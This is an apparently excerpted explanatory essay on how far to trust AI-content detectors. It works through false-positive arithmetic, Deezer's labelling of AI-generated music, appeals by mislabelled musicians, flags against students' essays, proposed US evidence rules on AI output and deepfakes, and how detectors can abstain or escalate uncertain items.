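These conditions can partly make up for one another. A well-measured error rate can justify some trust in an unexplained detector, at least until the material changes. The last two conditions concern the action, and they affect how sure the overseer needs to be because the right cut-off depends on how much harm a mistake does. The overseer needs to be at least 80% confident if a wrong label does four times as much harm as a correct one does good, and at least 99% confident if it does 99 times as much.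 Making an action reversible reduces the harm from a mistake, so weaker evidence can justify the action.

Showing that a detector has a low false positive rate requires testing it on many genuine items. If it flags none of n genuine items, its false positive rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ n (with 95% confidence). Showing that the rate is below 0.01% therefore requires about 30,000 genuine items with no false flags. The test items must also resemble the items the overseer will check.

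### Deezer's labels on AI music

The streaming service Deezer has used an AI music detector since January 2025. According to Deezer (2026), the company labels tracks that the detector identifies as fully AI-generated and keeps them out of automatic recommendations and editorial playlists, but listeners can still play them. *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026) reports that Deezer has excluded more than 42 million tracks from recommendations.

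Listeners would be of little help in checking these decisions. In a survey of 9,000 people that Deezer commissioned, 97% failed a blind test with two AI songs and one human song. But that figure may exaggerate how little they could hear, because it could partly reflect a tendency to answer "human". If people had to label each song, those who tossed a coin would get all three right one time in eight, far more often than 3%. Somebody who heard no difference but answered "human" 80% of the time would get all three right about 3% of the time.

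Generated tracks are common on Deezer, which makes its flags more trustworthy. Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026) reports nearly 90,000 a day, more than half of all deliveries on peak days. The company advertises 99.8% accuracy, but it explains this as missing 2 in 1,000 AI tracks, which doesn't measure how often it wrongly flags tracks by human musicians. Deezer's *Detect AI music*, a page for business customers, claims that this false positive rate is below 0.01%.

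Suppose Deezer receives 90,000 AI tracks and 80,000 human ones in a day. At a false positive rate of 0.01%, it would mislabel 8 human tracks a day, or about 2,900 a year. If the rate were actually 1%, it would mislabel 800 human tracks a day, though more than 99% of its flags would still be correct. Errors can harm thousands of musicians even when almost all flags are correct, so a service should measure both the share of its flags that are correct and the number of human tracks it mislabels.

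Deezer meets several of the other conditions fairly well. The peaks from upsampling have a known cause, which Afchar and colleagues worked out at Deezer. The company's commercial detector may use other features too. Distributors normally deliver high-quality files, so the detector avoids much of the compression applied to music later. Deezer can also remove a label, but it can't make up for the listeners an artist failed to gain while the label was there.

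Deezer's detector is more vulnerable to changes in generators. Michigan Public (2025) reported that Deezer's researchers had acknowledged that it could recognise songs from only certain tools and that people could get around it. Deezer has since reported progress in detecting songs from generators for which it has no training examples. However, it has published research on its methods and launched a free tool that checks playlists from 20 of the most common streaming platforms. A developer could use such access to find out which versions of a generator escape detection.

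The consequences of a flag are also growing. Deezer plans to let users exclude AI music from their searches by the end of 2026, so a mislabelled artist could disappear from those users' results. It also licenses the detector to distributors and royalty-collection societies, and advertises it as a guide to moderation and payment. A flag that is reliable enough to label music may not be reliable enough to justify stopping someone's income. Deezer itself withholds royalties when it finds that someone has manipulated stream counts, rather than because of an AI flag.

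### Who hears the appeal?

An appeal is useful only if somebody accepts responsibility for it. In the forum thread *How does iMusician evaluate and label tracks that use AI*, a musician named Elias describes singing without effects and using AI only for technical processing such as mastering. Elias's distributor still marked the music as AI-generated, which blocked it from some services. iMusician, another distributor, replied that streaming platforms make the final decision on labels. Elias then quoted a message from Deezer that referred questions about labelling back to the distributor. One musician's account is unconfirmed, but it illustrates how an appeal can fail when several companies use detectors and each refers the artist to another.

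Other companies offer a clearer way to appeal. Spotify labels artist profiles that it believes belong to AI-generated personas, and will let artists appeal against a mistaken label, according to Fortune (2026). Ditto Music's *My release was flagged as AI-generated. How do I prove it isn't?* asks musicians for project files, live footage, interviews and social media accounts with a long history. Project files are especially useful because they are largely independent of the trace that triggered the flag, so they are likely to expose an error that a second detector would repeat. Beginners will find it harder to provide a public history, because they may have made their music in a bedroom and never performed it.

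### An accusation against a student

Suppose a university checks eight essays from each of 1,000 honest students with a detector whose false positive rate is 1%. It will get about 80 false flags. If the errors are independent, they will fall on about 77 different students. If the detector reacts to particular styles of writing, the false flags will fall repeatedly on a smaller group of students, and a teacher may take the second flag as confirmation of the first.

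The best commercial detectors have had error rates well below 1% on ordinary English prose, but the university would need to know their error rates for its own students' work, including edited essays and essays by second-language writers. A flag also can't distinguish forbidden use of AI from help that the university allows. An accusation can damage a student's record and their relationship with their teachers even if the university later withdraws it. A flag is therefore a reasonable basis for asking to see drafts or talking to the student about the essay's argument, but a poor basis for a penalty without other evidence.

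### Evidence in court

A party in a court case may offer a detector's output as evidence or use it to challenge a recording as a deepfake. US federal courts have no special rule for either use, although judges have drafted one for each. Jesse Furman, the federal judge who chairs the committee, sets out the drafts in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026).

Proposed Rule 707 would close a gap in the rules for AI output. Rule 702 already requires expert witnesses to rely on sufficient data and reliable methods, reliably applied, but it doesn't clearly apply when a technician who knows nothing about an AI system runs it and reports the answer. Under the revised draft, the party offering the output would have to meet the same standards and would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the system works. The other side would have to receive reasonable notice.

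The draft's accompanying note says that when nobody can explain a system, the court should usually find that the party hasn't shown the method to be reliable. The party may overcome this by having an expert describe how developers trained the system and by presenting evidence of a low error rate, such as validation studies. Courts should also consider whether those tests resemble the case at hand and whether independent evaluators had access to the system. Because nobody can cross-examine a machine, a judge who admits the output should still consider warning jurors not to assume that it is reliable just because a machine produced it.

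Rule 707 is not in force and may never be. The committee published a first version for comment in August 2025, but in May 2026 it decided to consult technical experts instead of advancing the revised version. Proskauer, a law firm, reports that the committee above it also took no action in June. Trial lawyers had objected that the first version could make it harder to use routine evidence such as location data, and others worried about the cost of experts. The Department of Justice considered Rule 702 sufficient. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) put the earliest date for any version more than three years away.

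The other draft, Rule 901(c), covers suspected deepfakes. A party who challenges a recording would first have to present enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that someone had fabricated it with generative AI. The party offering the recording would then have to show that it was more likely than not authentic. The committee is holding this rule in reserve because few such disputes have reached the courts. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026) reports that 15 of 931 surveyed judges had faced one.

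Whether a flagged recording meets the standard of "more likely than not" depends on the base rate of fabrication. If a detector has a 95% hit rate and a 5% false positive rate, a flagged recording is more likely than not to be fabricated only if more than 5% of comparable recordings are. If only 1% are, a flagged recording still has about an 84% chance of being genuine. Challenged recordings are probably fake more often than recordings in general, but nobody has good figures on how much more often.

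A party could also try detectors until one gives the desired answer. If 20 independent detectors each have a 5% false positive rate, there is a 64% chance that at least one will flag a genuine recording. A court should therefore learn about every test that a party ran, including those that found nothing. The draft's first requirement is meant to stop people from casting doubt on genuine evidence just by mentioning deepfakes, but a party could easily get around it by running many tests and reporting only one that flagged the recording.

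### Abstaining and escalating

Boato and colleagues argue that forensic systems should abstain from a verdict when the evidence is weak or contradictory. They also want scores to be calibrated, so that about 80% of the items scored at 80% are generated. Calibration depends on the mix of items. The same newspaper detector's flags should be scored at 95% on an even mix but at 16% on readers' pictures.

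A system can decide when to abstain by measuring how unusual a new item's score would be in each of two reference sets, one of known genuine items and one of known generated items. If the score fits only one set, the system gives that answer. If it fits both, the item is ambiguous. If it fits neither, the item may come from an unfamiliar generator or have gone through unusual processing. In the last two cases, the system refers the item for further investigation or escalates it. This is a simple form of conformal prediction, a family of methods that limit error rates provided that new items resemble the reference sets.

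Abstaining on uncertain items can leave most items without a verdict. For example, a detector might have a d′ of 2, with scores for genuine and generated items that form two bell curves of equal width. If its cut-offs were set so that it wrongly flagged 1% of genuine items and wrongly cleared 1% of generated ones, it would give no verdict on about 62% of items. On an even mix of genuine and generated items, about 2.6% of its verdicts would be wrong, because the errors are 1% of all items but the verdicts cover only 38% of them. A detector with a d′ of 4 could meet the same error limits while abstaining on only about 4% of items.

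The guarantee also weakens when a new generator appears, because its pictures may score the same as genuine photographs. The system would label them genuine with high confidence instead of abstaining. An overseer can guard against this by regularly testing the detector on output from new generators and replacing the reference sets.

Escalation helps only if the next stage has better evidence. Sending 62% of pictures to a reviewer who performs near chance would mostly add delay and confident mistakes. A newsroom might ask the photographer for the original file, and a music service might ask for the project files. If no such files exist, the overseer may have to leave the question open and choose an action that does little harm if the item is genuine.
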